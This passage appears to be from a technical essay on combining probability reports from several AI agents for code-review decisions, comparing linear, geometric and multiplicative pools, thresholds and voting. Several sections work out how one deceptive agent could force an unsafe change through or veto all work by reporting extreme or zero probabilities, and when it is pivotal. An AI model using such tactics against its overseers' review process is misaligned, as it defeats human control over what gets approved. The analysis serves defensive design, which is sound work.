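The most serious objection to linear pooling is that it handles new evidence inconsistently. Suppose a test passes 90% of safe changes and 10% of unsafe ones. Before the test, one agent gives a change a 0.9 probability of being safe and another gives it 0.1. The change then passes the test.

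1. If the group pools first, its average is 0.5, and the test result raises it to 0.90.
2. If the agents update first, they move to 0.99 and 0.50, and their average is 0.74.

Geometric pooling gives 0.90 either way. This property, called external Bayesianity, means that the result is the same whether the agents update on shared evidence before or after pooling. Dietrich and List warn that without it, someone could manipulate the result by choosing when to disclose information. For example, if the group approves changes at 0.8 or above, a deceiver that controls the test result could block this change by showing the agents the result before they report.

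Elkin and Pettigrew question whether external Bayesianity is always desirable. In their example, Daniel thinks a horse probably won yesterday's race and Fang thinks it probably lost. When both learn that it won, Daniel seems to deserve more weight in predicting today's race. Linear pooling can allow for this. Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that pooling before updating gives the same result as updating before pooling if the group multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member had given the evidence, then rescales the weights. In the code test, the first agent had given a pass probability 0.82 and the second had given it 0.18. Using those numbers as the new weights, the weighted average of the updated reports is 0.90.

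The choice between geometric and multiplicative pooling depends on whether the agents have the same evidence or independent evidence. Suppose five agents each start with a probability of 0.5 that a change is safe, and a safe change is four times as likely to pass a test as an unsafe one. If all five see the same pass, each moves to 0.8. Geometric pooling correctly returns 0.8 for the group, while multiplicative pooling counts the one result five times and returns 0.999. If each agent instead sees a pass on a different, independent test, 0.999 is correct and geometric pooling's 0.8 is far too low.

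The corresponding axiom for private evidence, individualwise Bayesianity, requires the group's result to be the same whether one member learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pooling satisfies this axiom. It does so because updating multiplies a probability by a factor that measures the evidence, and the product is the same whether that factor is applied to one member's report or to the group's result.

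No rule can handle both shared and private evidence correctly. Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019), considers evidence that is not itself among the propositions on which the members report, such as a test result in a group that reports only on safety. To handle such evidence correctly, the weights in a geometric formula must sum to 1 if the evidence is shared, but each must equal 1 if it is private. The two conditions can't both hold in a group of two or more. If reviewers all read the same code and then run independent tests, multiplicative pooling still works as long as *P*₀ corrects for what they believed after reading the code. Dietrich and List add that evidence shared by only some members requires a more complicated formula.

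Multiplicative pooling also requires knowing what probability the agents started from. In *Bayesian Group Belief*, Dietrich (2010) considers a group whose members all give a hypothesis a probability of 70% after seeing independent private evidence. If they started at 50%, each member found evidence for the hypothesis, so the group's probability should be above 70%. If they started at 90%, each found evidence against it, so the group's probability should be below 70%. Dietrich's formula multiplies the reported probabilities and divides by the shared starting probability raised to the power *n* − 1. For five agents, it gives 98.6% if they started at 50% and 1% if they started at 90%.

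In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) tested this correction with language models. In one task, three agents each had a private sensor reading that was 70% reliable, and all three saw the same inspection result. The corrected product gave exactly the right probability for all 32 combinations of observations. In another, one agent saw a customer's requirements and the other saw a product's specifications, and the question was whether they matched. The corrected product was right in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the underlying facts was right in all 60.

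For example, two agents might be asked whether a plug fits a socket, when each comes in two equally likely types and only matching types fit. If one agent sees only the plug and the other sees only the socket, each must put the probability of a fit at 50%. They could find the answer by telling each other which type they saw, but no pooling formula can recover it from the two probabilities.

Overlapping evidence causes the opposite problem, false confidence. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, multiply the probabilities of several language models on multiple-choice questions. They state that the product is exact only if the models' private information is independent given the correct answer, and that shared training data make it overconfident. In their experiments, performance changed gradually as the overlap grew. But those agents were all honest, and a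 deceptive agent can report as much confidence as it likes from the start.

### How far one member can move each pool

A linear pool with equal weights averages the members' probabilities, so one of *n* members can move the result by at most 1/*n*. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that linear pooling is equivalent to a random dictatorship, which picks a member with a probability equal to its weight and adopts that member's opinion. They consider this a drawback because the member picked may have aims that oppose everyone else's. But in a group of five equally weighted members, a deceiver would be picked only one time in five.

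Geometric pooling also gives each member a weight of 1/*n*, but it averages log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies a member's odds by about ten, as does moving from 0.50 to 0.91. In a linear pool of five, one member's move from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the result by less than 0.002.

In profile A, the honest agents report 0.40, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 for the chance that an unsafe change is safe. The deceiver believes 0.05 but can report anything. With no correction for a starting probability, the three pools give these results:

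| Deceiver's report | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 0.999 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.995 |
| 0.999999 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.999995 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |

In the row for 0.999, the honest agents' odds multiply to about 0.196. Multiplying that by the deceiver's odds of 999 gives odds of about 196, or a probability of 0.995. The fifth root of 196 gives odds of about 2.87, or a probability of 0.74.

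The deceiver has to report 0.90 to force approval through the linear pool, but 0.84 is enough for either of the other two methods. The linear pool never rises above 0.52, which might prompt a second look, while multiplicative pooling can make the unsafe change look almost certainly safe.

The difference is larger in Profile B, where the honest reports are 0.55, 0.55, 0.05 and 0.10. The linear pool rejects the change whatever the deceiver reports, but a report of 0.999 raises the geometric pool to 0.61 and the multiplicative pool to 0.90. If every honest report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the deceiver can always force approval under either of these two pools by reporting a probability close enough to 1.

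Correcting for a starting probability forces a deceiver to report a more extreme probability, but it doesn't limit how far that report can move the result. If 90% of all changes are safe, the honest reports in profile A are strong evidence of a flaw, and the corrected product is only 0.03 when the deceiver reports 0.999. A report of 0.99998 raises it to 0.60.

### The veto

A report near 0 pulls a geometric pool down much further than it pulls down an average. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one expert at 0.001 and another at 0.5. Their geometric pool is about 0.03, while their average is 0.25. A report of exactly 0 is a veto, because any product with a zero in it is zero. A deceiver can block a good change by giving "safe" a probability of 0, or force through a bad one by giving "unsafe" a probability of 0.

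Dietrich states this feature as an axiom called certainty adoption, under which the group must be certain of anything any one member is certain of. He finds it plausible for rational agents, since a member that is certain presumably has conclusive evidence or arguments. This does not hold for a deceptive member, which can claim certainty without evidence.

If one agent gives "safe" a probability of 0 and another gives "unsafe" a probability of 0, every product is zero and the formula gives no result. An honest agent can therefore block a deceiver's veto only by leaving the group without a result. Dietrich proved that, for the kind of shared evidence that requires weights summing to 1, the only extended rules that cover such cases and still respond correctly to evidence are dictatorships. For private evidence, no rule can do both, given mild conditions on how the rule behaves.

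Engineers found the same weakness when combining classifiers, programs that assign inputs to categories. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) warns that under the product rule, one low score from any classifier practically eliminates a category. *Performance-Agnostic Fusion of Probabilistic Classifier Outputs* (2020) reports that of the several combination rules Kittler and colleagues compared, adding the probabilities, which is in effect linear pooling, gave the best results. They attributed this to the sum being less sensitive to errors in individual classifiers. Those errors were accidental, whereas a deceptive agent can choose the most damaging error.

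### Capping the reports

An obvious remedy is to cap the reports, for example by treating anything above 0.95 as 0.95 and anything below 0.05 as 0.05. A cap removes the veto and limits how far one member can move a geometric pool. If the highest permitted report is *h*, one member can change the pool's log-odds by at most (2/*n*) · ln(*h*/(1 − *h*)). With five agents and a cap of 0.95, one member can shift the group's probability by up to 0.29. Lowering the cap to about 0.88 would reduce that maximum to 0.20, the most that one member can shift an uncapped linear pool.

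Even then, the group would wrongly accept the change in profile A. With a cap of 0.95, the geometric pool still gives 0.57 and the multiplicative pool 0.79. The pools reject the change only if the cap is below 0.84. At 0.80, they give 0.49 and 0.44. Capping also generally helps multiplicative pooling less, because one member's report still counts in full, without division by *n*.

A cap removes some of the properties that make these formulas attractive. If all five agents report 0.99, a geometric pool capped at 0.95 returns 0.95, so it no longer preserves unanimity. It also loses external Bayesianity, because the result now depends on whether the agents pool before or after updating on shared evidence. If five agents at 0.5 pool first and then see evidence that favours "safe" by 99 to 1, the group ends at 0.99. If they update first, the cap limits the group to 0.95.

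The main drawback of setting a minimum probability is that it loses honest agents' best evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows how low probabilities can help, using the example of a monster that may be under any of three beds. Suppose one expert looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees it. Each gives 0.04% to the bed it checked and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Linear pooling gives the third bed only 49.98%, although the two searches together point clearly to it. Geometric pooling gives it about 95%, but only 61% if no report may go below 5%.

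Code review often depends on one agent noticing what the others missed. Suppose four honest agents each report 0.80, and a fifth, also honest, finds a serious flaw and reports 0.001. Without a cap, the geometric pool gives 0.43 and the multiplicative pool 0.20, so the group rejects the change under either method. If reports are capped at 0.05 and 0.95, the pools give 0.63 and 0.93, and the group wrongly approves it. Linear pooling gives 0.64 even without a cap, so the group wrongly approves the change under that method too.

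## Turning the group's probability into a yes-or-no decision

In the last example, one agent found a serious flaw, but the group still approved the change because its linear pool of 0.64 was above the threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the group would have rejected it. The right threshold depends on how harmful it is to approve a bad change compared with rejecting a good one.

### Choosing the threshold

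The standard rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, applies to automated classifiers, is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that approving an unsafe change costs $9,000 in repairs, rejecting a safe one costs $1,000 in delays, and correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that the change is safe, approval has an expected cost of $9,000 × (1 − *p*) and rejection has an expected cost of $1,000 × *p*. Approval is at least as cheap when

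*p* ≥ 9,000 / (9,000 + 1,000) = 0.9.

A threshold of 0.5 is therefore right only if the two mistakes are equally harmful. At 0.9, the group rejects many changes that are probably safe. Similarly, a bank in Elkan's example refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a payment earns 2% of its value if it is legitimate and loses all of it if it is fraudulent. The threshold for approval is then about 0.77 for a $50 payment and 0.96 for a $1,000 payment. Developers could likewise set a higher threshold for changes to login code than for changes to a help page.

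A cost-based threshold works only if the group's number is accurate as a probability. Geometric and multiplicative pooling always agree at a threshold of 0.5 but can disagree at 0.9. If five agents each report 0.8, geometric pooling gives 0.8 and the group rejects, while multiplicative pooling gives 0.999 and the group approves. Elkan notes that some classifiers rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme, and recommends using data to find the score that corresponds to the intended threshold. A group of agents would need a record of past outcomes to do this.

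### Before or after combining

Pooling applies the threshold once, to the group's probability, while voting applies a threshold to each agent's probability and then counts the results. Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, mention both orders as ways to turn individual probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs for a group.

Applying the threshold before or after combining the reports can change the decision, even if every agent is honest. With a threshold of 0.9, reports of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.40 produce three of five votes to approve, but their mean is 0.73. Reports of 0.99, 0.99, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.88 produce two votes to approve, but their mean is 0.92.

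In a vote, the costs affect the decision only if the agents take them into account. An agent asked only "Is this change safe?" may well say yes at any probability above 0.5. Five agents that each put the probability of safety at 0.6 would then all approve the change, although approval has six times the expected cost of rejection. Requiring a larger majority would not change the result, because the vote is unanimous.

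### The dilemma returns

Linear pooling gave the three code reviewers coherent probabilities of 2/3 for "secure", 2/3 for "correct" and 1/3 for "approve". But if the group applies a threshold of 1/2 to each proposition, it again contradicts itself by accepting "secure" and "correct" while rejecting "approve".

The same thing happens when the agents are slightly unsure. Pivato (2008), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Probabilistic Judgement Aggregation*, gives an example with three jurors whose probabilities all lie between 0.05 and 0.95. Their linear pool assigns the three propositions probabilities of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. The group could avoid the contradiction by accepting only propositions above 0.7 and rejecting only those below 0.3, but then it would leave all three undecided. Pivato adds that however wide the undecided range is, the contradiction will return for some larger set of connected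 propositions.

A single agent can have this problem too. Suppose it thinks a change is equally likely to be secure and correct, secure but incorrect, or correct but insecure. Its probabilities are again 2/3 for secure, 2/3 for correct and 1/3 for both. Dietrich and List develop this parallel in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* (2018), treating possible states of the world like voters and a proposition's probability like its share of the vote.

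The best-known case of this kind is the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 chance of losing. If that probability is high enough to accept that a given ticket will lose, it is high enough to accept the same about every ticket. Together, these conclusions imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

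Dietrich and List prove that the problem is general. On a richly connected agenda, such as one on which the agents also judge the approval rule, no method of turning probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every coherent set of probabilities.
- Its answers are complete and consistent.
- If every probability is already 0 or 1, it leaves the answers as they are.
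- Its answer on each proposition depends only on that proposition's probability.

The proof turns any such method into a voting rule. The group calculates the share of agents that accept each proposition, treats these shares as probabilities, and applies the method to them. This rule gives every agent equal weight. But a version of Arrow's theorem for yes-or-no judgments shows that any voting rule with the corresponding properties must be a dictatorship, so no such method can exist.

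Allowing the group to leave questions open helps very little if it must still accept whatever follows from its beliefs. Dietrich and List show that the group can then accept only propositions with a probability of 1. Wang and Kim find a similar result for rules that derive the group's beliefs directly from the members' probabilities. If all members have equal weight, the group can accept a proposition only when every member is certain of it, so one agent at 0.99 prevents acceptance.

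The group can use a lower threshold if it doesn't have to accept everything its beliefs imply. The limit that keeps supermajority votes consistent then works for probabilities too. For the code reviewers, a proposition needs a probability above 2/3. "Secure", "correct" and "do not approve" are each at exactly 2/3, so the group accepts none of them. This limit depends only on how the propositions are connected, not on how much harm mistakes would do. With a checklist of 99 premises, a proposition would need a probability above 0.99, even if the harm from mistakes justified a threshold of only 0.6.

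### Why a cleverer formula does not help

Douven and Romeijn show in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox* that refinements of majority voting, such as accepting a proposition with majority support unless other majorities count against it, fail if the rule is "structural". A structural rule ignores the content of the propositions and the order in which they come up. Majority voting is structural, and so are many more complicated rules that let the answer on one proposition depend on the votes on others.

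The argument for the three reviewers resembles List and Pettit's. Two reviewers support each of the claims "secure", "correct" and "do not approve", and swapping two reviewers turns one claim into another. A structural rule that accepts one of these claims must therefore accept all three.

The general proof starts with any proposition that the group accepts but at least one agent rejects. Swapping that agent with each supporter in turn produces a set of propositions that no agent accepts in full. A structural rule must accept all of them, although they contradict one another. The theorem assumes that the agenda contains every combination of its propositions, any two agents disagree about something, and the group accepts the conjunction of any propositions it accepts. Under these assumptions, only a unanimity rule avoids the contradiction.

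Douven and Romeijn accept that this may be less troubling for voting than for the lottery paradox, since there can be good reasons to make a voting rule depend on what the propositions mean. Developers have such a reason, because they know which proposition leads to an action and which ones support it.

### Decide only on the action, or pool the premises

Pivato would apply a threshold only to the action. A jury normally has to choose what to do, and it can choose the action with the best expected result without giving a verdict on every relevant proposition. The code reviewers would compare the 1/3 for "approve" with their threshold and reject the change. They could still tell the programmer that "secure" and "correct" each have a probability of 2/3. But some institutions need definite answers on the premises. Pivato acknowledges that legal reasoning works this way but regards it as a shortcut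 for weighing consequences, which is little help to a court that has to rule on whether a contract existed.

Alternatively, the group can use Dietrich and List's premise-based pooling, which combines the members' probabilities for each basic proposition, then calculates the probability of the conclusion using an estimate of how the premises are correlated. If security and correctness are independent, the reviewers' pooled premises give "approve" a probability of 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, so the estimated correlation can determine whether it reaches a threshold of 0.5. If one of the agents may be deceptive, it would be safer to estimate the correlation from past changes than to ask the agents.

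Dietrich and List require independence only for the premises. If the premises are suitably connected and the group is certain of whatever all its members are certain of, pooling is again linear, but only on the premises.

The group must still apply the threshold last. If it applies the threshold to each premise and then derives the conclusion by logic, it is as exposed to false reports as under premise-based voting. In the earlier group of five, two honest agents rejected the first premise, the other two rejected the second, and the deceiver accepted both. If all five report certainties, each premise has a pooled probability of 0.6 and passes a threshold of 0.5, so the group approves the change. If the group instead multiplies the two probabilities first, it gets 0.36 and rejects the change. Pooling the agents' probabilities for "approve" directly gives 0.20.

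In a group of five, direct pooling also lets one member move the conclusion's probability by at most 0.20, compared with 0.36 if the group pools two independent premises separately and multiplies the results. For example, if four honest agents are certain of both premises, a deceiver that reports 0 for each lowers each premise's pooled probability from 1 to 0.8, and their product from 1 to 0.64.

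Dietrich and List (2018) also consider choosing the consistent set of answers closest to the probabilities. The three reviewers' original sets of answers tie for closest, so the group would need a tie-breaking rule.

### When one deceiver decides the outcome

If the group applies a threshold only to the action, we can work out exactly when a deceiver is pivotal. Suppose the deceiver wants approval, although its honest report would be 0. Let *n* be the number of members, *t* the threshold and *S* the sum of the honest agents' reports.

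1. If the deceiver reports 0, the mean is *S*/*n*, and the group rejects the change when *S* < *nt*.
2. If the deceiver reports 1, the mean is (*S* + 1)/*n*, and the group approves the change when *S* ≥ *nt* − 1.

The lie therefore reverses the decision exactly when *nt* − 1 ≤ *S* < *nt*. If the deceiver's honest report would be some other number *b*, the upper limit becomes *nt* − *b*.

In a majority vote with an odd number of members, the deceiver can change the result only when the honest votes are tied. The table applies both conditions to profiles A and B and two further examples. The threshold is 0.5, so the deceiver can reverse the decision based on the mean when 1.5 ≤ *S* < 2.5.

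| Honest reports | Sum | Pivotal under the mean? | Votes to approve | Pivotal in the vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A: 0.40, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 1.60 | yes | 0 | no |
| Profile B: 0.55, 0.55, 0.05, 0.10 | 1.25 | no | 2 | yes |
| Confident, even split: 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.00 | yes | 2 | yes |
| Confident rejection: 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.45 | no | 0 | no |

The mean is vulnerable when the honest agents' average is close to the threshold. This is likely when a change is hard to judge and most agents are unsure, even if they all lean the same way. The vote is vulnerable when the honest agents split evenly, however sure they are. This might happen if half of them look for one kind of flaw and half for another. A deceiver can reverse the vote but not the mean only when the honest agents split evenly and one side is much surer than the other, as in profile B.

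Larger groups make both conditions rarer. With 21 members and a threshold of 0.5, the deceiver can reverse the mean's decision only if the honest average is between 0.475 and 0.525, compared with 0.375 to 0.625 for five members. For the vote, suppose each honest agent independently has a 30% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe change. Four honest agents then tie 26% of the time, and twenty tie 3% of the time. If the honest agents always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they use the same language model, they never tie. The deceiver's vote then never changes the result, but the group still approves 30% of unsafe changes.

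The same conditions apply to a deceiver that wants to block a good change, if its honest report would be 1 and it reports 0. With five members and a threshold of 0.9, the deceiver can block any approval under the mean, because four reports of 1 and one of 0 average 0.8. In general, every member has a veto under the mean if the threshold is above (*n* − 1)/*n*. At the same 0.9 threshold, a group of ten can overcome a report of 0 only if the other nine all report 1. In a group of twenty, the other nineteen need to average about 0.95.

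A veto may be acceptable when blocking a safe change is only a ninth as bad as approving an unsafe one, but a deceptive agent could stop all work by vetoing every change. A majority vote in which each agent applies the 0.9 threshold avoids this, because the deceiver can change the result only when the other agents are tied. However, the group will then approve some changes for which the mean reported probability is well below 0.9, as it did when three agents reported 0.95 and two reported 0.40.

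## How accurate each method is when every agent is honest

Most groups of agents will contain no deceiver most of the time, so a procedure that resists lies still has to be accurate on ordinary code changes. It may resist lies by ignoring information that honest agents could have supplied.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% if *p* is above one half and falls if *p* is below one half.

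If each agent is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of 21 is right 97% of the time. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and 17%.

Independence means that once we know the right answer, learning that one agent is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. Independent agents can still agree very often. If two independent agents are each right 95% of the time, they will both be right, and therefore agree, on about nine questions in ten.

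Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that if the agents are also equally accurate and every option is equally likely to be correct, no method that uses only the agents' votes is right more often than majority voting. The condition that every option is equally likely matters in code review. If 90% of changes are safe and each agent is right 70% of the time, a change that three of five agents reject still has a 79% chance of being safe.

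### What a vote leaves out

An agent's probability determines its vote, but many different probabilities produce the same vote. Suppose five agents each start at 0.5, see independent evidence, and report 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.05 and 0.05 for the chance that a change is safe. A majority vote approves the change by three to two. Multiplying the odds, which is correct for independent evidence, gives a 0.5% chance that the change is safe.

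An ideal user of the reports would know how they relate to the truth and would update on them by Bayes' rule. Such a user never does better with votes than with probabilities, because it could calculate the votes from the probabilities. In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell proved more generally that if one source of information can be produced from another by calculation or by adding noise, an ideal user does at least as well with the original source, whatever decision it faces.

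Zhang and colleagues apply Blackwell's theorem to groups of language models to show that neither a vote nor a debate can be more informative than all the agents' private information combined. But the same is true of any pool of probabilities, including the product they recommend, because agents also calculate their probabilities from private information. In the earlier example of the plug and the socket, both agents reported 50% and their probabilities contained nothing useful.

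The theorem also applies only to ideal users. Combining probabilities with a poor formula can be less accurate than taking a majority vote, and most of the evidence below is about when that happens.

*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) gives an example of how votes can hide information. Experts advise whether to buy a stock, and each sees one of two signals. The stock has a 40% chance of rising after the better signal and no chance after the worse one. A perfectly rational expert says "sell" in both cases, so a hundred of them are no more useful than one. A less rational expert mistakenly says "buy" 27% of the time after the better signal and less than 1% of the time after the worse one. This expert gives worse advice alone, but in a group the number of mistaken "buy" votes reveals which signals the experts saw, and a user who knows how to interpret the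 votes does slightly better than with rational experts. The experts could have conveyed the same information without mistakes by reporting 40% or 0%.

Huang and colleagues then ask how to count votes without knowing what signals the experts receive. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the rule's expected payoff and that of a rule designed with full knowledge of the signals. If the experts' signals are independent given the truth and their choices are noisy enough, the best rule is a simple majority. For very rational experts in larger groups, such as groups of five, a more complicated count can do better. The result supports majority voting over other ways of counting votes but doesn't compare votes with probabilities.

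The tests of this idea used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, at different temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In one test, the model saw a ball and guessed which of two boxes it came from, and in another it answered 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Single answers were most accurate at temperature 0, but votes among three or five answers were more accurate at higher temperatures. This is partly because a model at temperature 0 gives nearly the same answer every time, so taking five votes adds little to taking one.

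### Averages and medians

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The mean of several forecasts never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. Suppose two agents report probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 that a change is safe, and it turns out to be safe. Their scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while their mean report of 0.7 scores 0.09. The improvement, here 0.04, always equals the variance of the reports, so averaging helps more when the agents disagree more. This holds even if the agents' judgments aren't independent. The mean can still score worse than the best agent, which scored 0.01 here.

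A geometric pool averages log-odds, so a report near 0 lowers it sharply. When every agent is honest, this can be an advantage. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* gives the example of a weather model that puts the chance of a hurricane at 0.1% and a less informed one that puts it at 20%. The mean is about 10%, which could prompt an evacuation, while the geometric pool is about 1.6%. If the model with the low forecast is well calibrated, it probably has good evidence, so the geometric pool is closer to what we should believe.

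The paper matches linear pooling with the Brier score and geometric pooling with the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises a forecaster for giving a tiny probability to something that happens. Under each score, the matching pool gives the largest guaranteed improvement over a randomly chosen expert, whatever the outcome. The choice of pool therefore depends partly on whether the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters, as it usually does for a severe security flaw.

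Evidence on which pool is more accurate in practice is mixed. The same paper cites empirical work in which geometric pooling often beat linear pooling, but notes that simple averages often beat more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit past data too closely.

For estimates without an upper limit, the median has a clearer advantage. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) showed photographs to three vision-language models and asked them to estimate a person's weight, an object's weight or a product's price, with 100 items of each kind. The median was significantly more accurate than the mean wherever they could test the difference. On average, the median of the three models' temperature-0 answers was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses. The median's price estimates were still off by 88% on average when the models saw only a photograph, and by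 45% when they also saw the product's title.

In *AIA Forecaster*, by contrast, the mean, median and trimmed mean of ten probabilities had almost identical scores. One likely reason is that a probability can never be off by more than 1, whereas a wild guess at a price can be a hundred times too high and distort the mean.

Talebirad and colleagues also found that raising the temperature gave no significant benefit, while combining different models did. This differs from Huang and colleagues' result, but the tasks were also different. Random variation in a model's answers to a mathematics question can show that the model is uncertain, but random variation around a biased estimate of someone's weight does not remove the bias.

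### Pushing the pooled forecast outwards

Averaging often gives forecasts that are too cautious, as it did for the five agents that each reported 0.8 after seeing independent evidence. Forecasting researchers correct for this by extremizing, which means moving the pooled probability away from 0.5. A common formula raises the odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

*q*/(1 − *q*) = (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*a*

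Here *p* is the pooled probability and *q* is the extremized one. With *a* = 2, a pool of 0.7 becomes 0.84 and a pool of 0.8 becomes 0.94. Extremizing a geometric pool of *n* members with *a* = *n* gives the multiplicative pool. Extremizing by a smaller power is therefore a compromise between treating all the evidence as shared and treating it all as independent.

In a 2014 paper, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons to extremize. The first is that a probability can't go above 1 or below 0, so random errors in reports near the ends of the scale tend to pull the mean towards the middle. The second is that each forecaster is cautious because it may lack information that others have. The group has that information, so its forecast should be closer to 0 or 1 than its members' forecasts. The first problem affects the mean much more than the median, while the second affects both.

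In the same year, Ville Satopää, Baron and colleagues applied an extremized average of log-odds to forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. This average was more accurate than several widely used alternatives. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) offers a partial explanation. In its model, when forecasters have different amounts of information, extremizing the pooled forecast slightly is more likely to improve it than to make it worse. Extremizing can still make the forecast worse, especially if the forecasters share most of their evidence.

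How far to push depends on what the agents know, which the user often can't see. Neyman and Roughgarden look for methods that do well whatever the experts' information in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021). They score each method on a scale where 0 means no better than always guessing the long-run average and 1 means as good as knowing all the experts' evidence. Without restrictions on the experts' information, no method can guarantee more than 0, because each expert's information may be useless until someone combines it with the others', as with the plug and the socket.

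They therefore assume a form of diminishing returns, in which each further piece of evidence adds less than it would alone.

| Experts | Pick one at random | Average | Limit for any method that doesn't know the long-run average | Average, then extremize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.360 | 0.412 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.265 | 0.314 |

The figures for picking at random use a weaker form of the assumption, under which no method can guarantee more. All the figures are worst cases over what honest experts might know, so they don't apply if an expert lies. They show that a plain average is close to the best available method when the user has only the forecasts.

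Neyman and Roughgarden extremize away from the long-run average instead of 0.5. In their example, the economy has grown by 3% a year on average, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The mean is 1.33%, which is 1.67 points below the long-run average. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 increases that gap to 2.5 points and gives a forecast of 0.5%.

For code review, the two approaches can move the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose 90% of changes are safe and the agents' mean for a particular change is 0.8. The agents' evidence has lowered the chance that the change is safe, so extremizing away from 0.9 by a factor of 1.5 lowers the estimate further, to 0.75. Extremizing away from 0.5 with *a* = 2 raises it to 0.94. A group with an approval threshold of 0.9 would then approve the change even though its reviewers had found evidence against it.

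Extremizing also enlarges a deceiver's effect. In a linear pool of five, one member can move the result by at most 0.20 without extremizing, but by up to 0.30 with a factor of 1.5. In a geometric pool, the power *a* multiplies every member's influence on the log-odds. In profile A, changing the deceiver's report from 0.05 to 0.999 moves the geometric pool from 0.29 to 0.74. With *a* = 2, the same change moves it from 0.14 to 0.89.

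Pushing the mean away from 0.5 never changes the decision when the threshold is 0.5, but it can at higher thresholds. Suppose four honest agents report 0.75 and the threshold is 0.9. A deceiver that reports 1 raises the mean only to 0.80, and the group rejects the change. Extremizing with *a* = 2 raises that 0.80 to 0.94, and the group approves it. If the deceiver had reported its true belief of 0.05, the extremized result would have been 0.71.

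### Products against votes and debates

Zhang and colleagues tested the multiplicative pool on five models from different companies, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered every question five times. A separate program measured how well each response matched each option, and a small neural network calibrated these scores into probabilities, so the models did not state their own. The table compares the product of these probabilities with a majority vote and with the most accurate of twelve debate set-ups on each benchmark.

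| Benchmark | Majority vote | Best debate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 84.9% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Formal logic | 61.9% | 71.4% | 73.7% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 80.3% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Common sense | 85.3% | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| Predicting which reply people prefer | 56.3% | 58.7% | 59.0% |
| Medical entrance exams | 61.7% | 62.7% | 64.7% |

The product beats the vote by 2.7 to 11.8 percentage points. Its lead over the best debate is at most 2.2 points, and on three benchmarks it is less than half a point, which is within the variation between runs. But no single debate set-up was best on every benchmark, and the product takes much less compute because it needs no debate.

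The comparison with voting doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying probabilities, because the product also benefited from a calibration step. Zhang and colleagues found only marginal gains from multiplying the raw scores without that step. Calibrating the best single model gave part of the improvement without any pooling. These results favour calibrated probabilities over votes, but they give little reason to multiply uncalibrated scores.

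### Weighting the votes

A group can also improve on a plain majority by giving more accurate agents more weight. Ai and colleagues prove that if errors are independent and both options are equally likely to be correct, the best weight for an agent with accuracy *x* is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), the log-odds of its being right. An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The first agent outweighs four of the second kind combined, so in a group of those five, the most accurate rule always follows the first agent.

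Developers often don't know how accurate their agents are. Ai and colleagues' second method needs no answer key because it uses correlations between the agents' answers. It compares the number of votes an answer receives with the number expected if the other agents had answered differently. Suppose two agents are always right and two guess at random between two options. A majority vote with random tie-breaking is right seven times in eight. The correlation method is always right, because over many questions the two good agents always agree with each other, while each guesser agrees with any other agent only about half the time.

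The gains were smaller in tests on real data. Ai and colleagues combined four models, including GPT-4o, and estimated each model's accuracy from the correlations.

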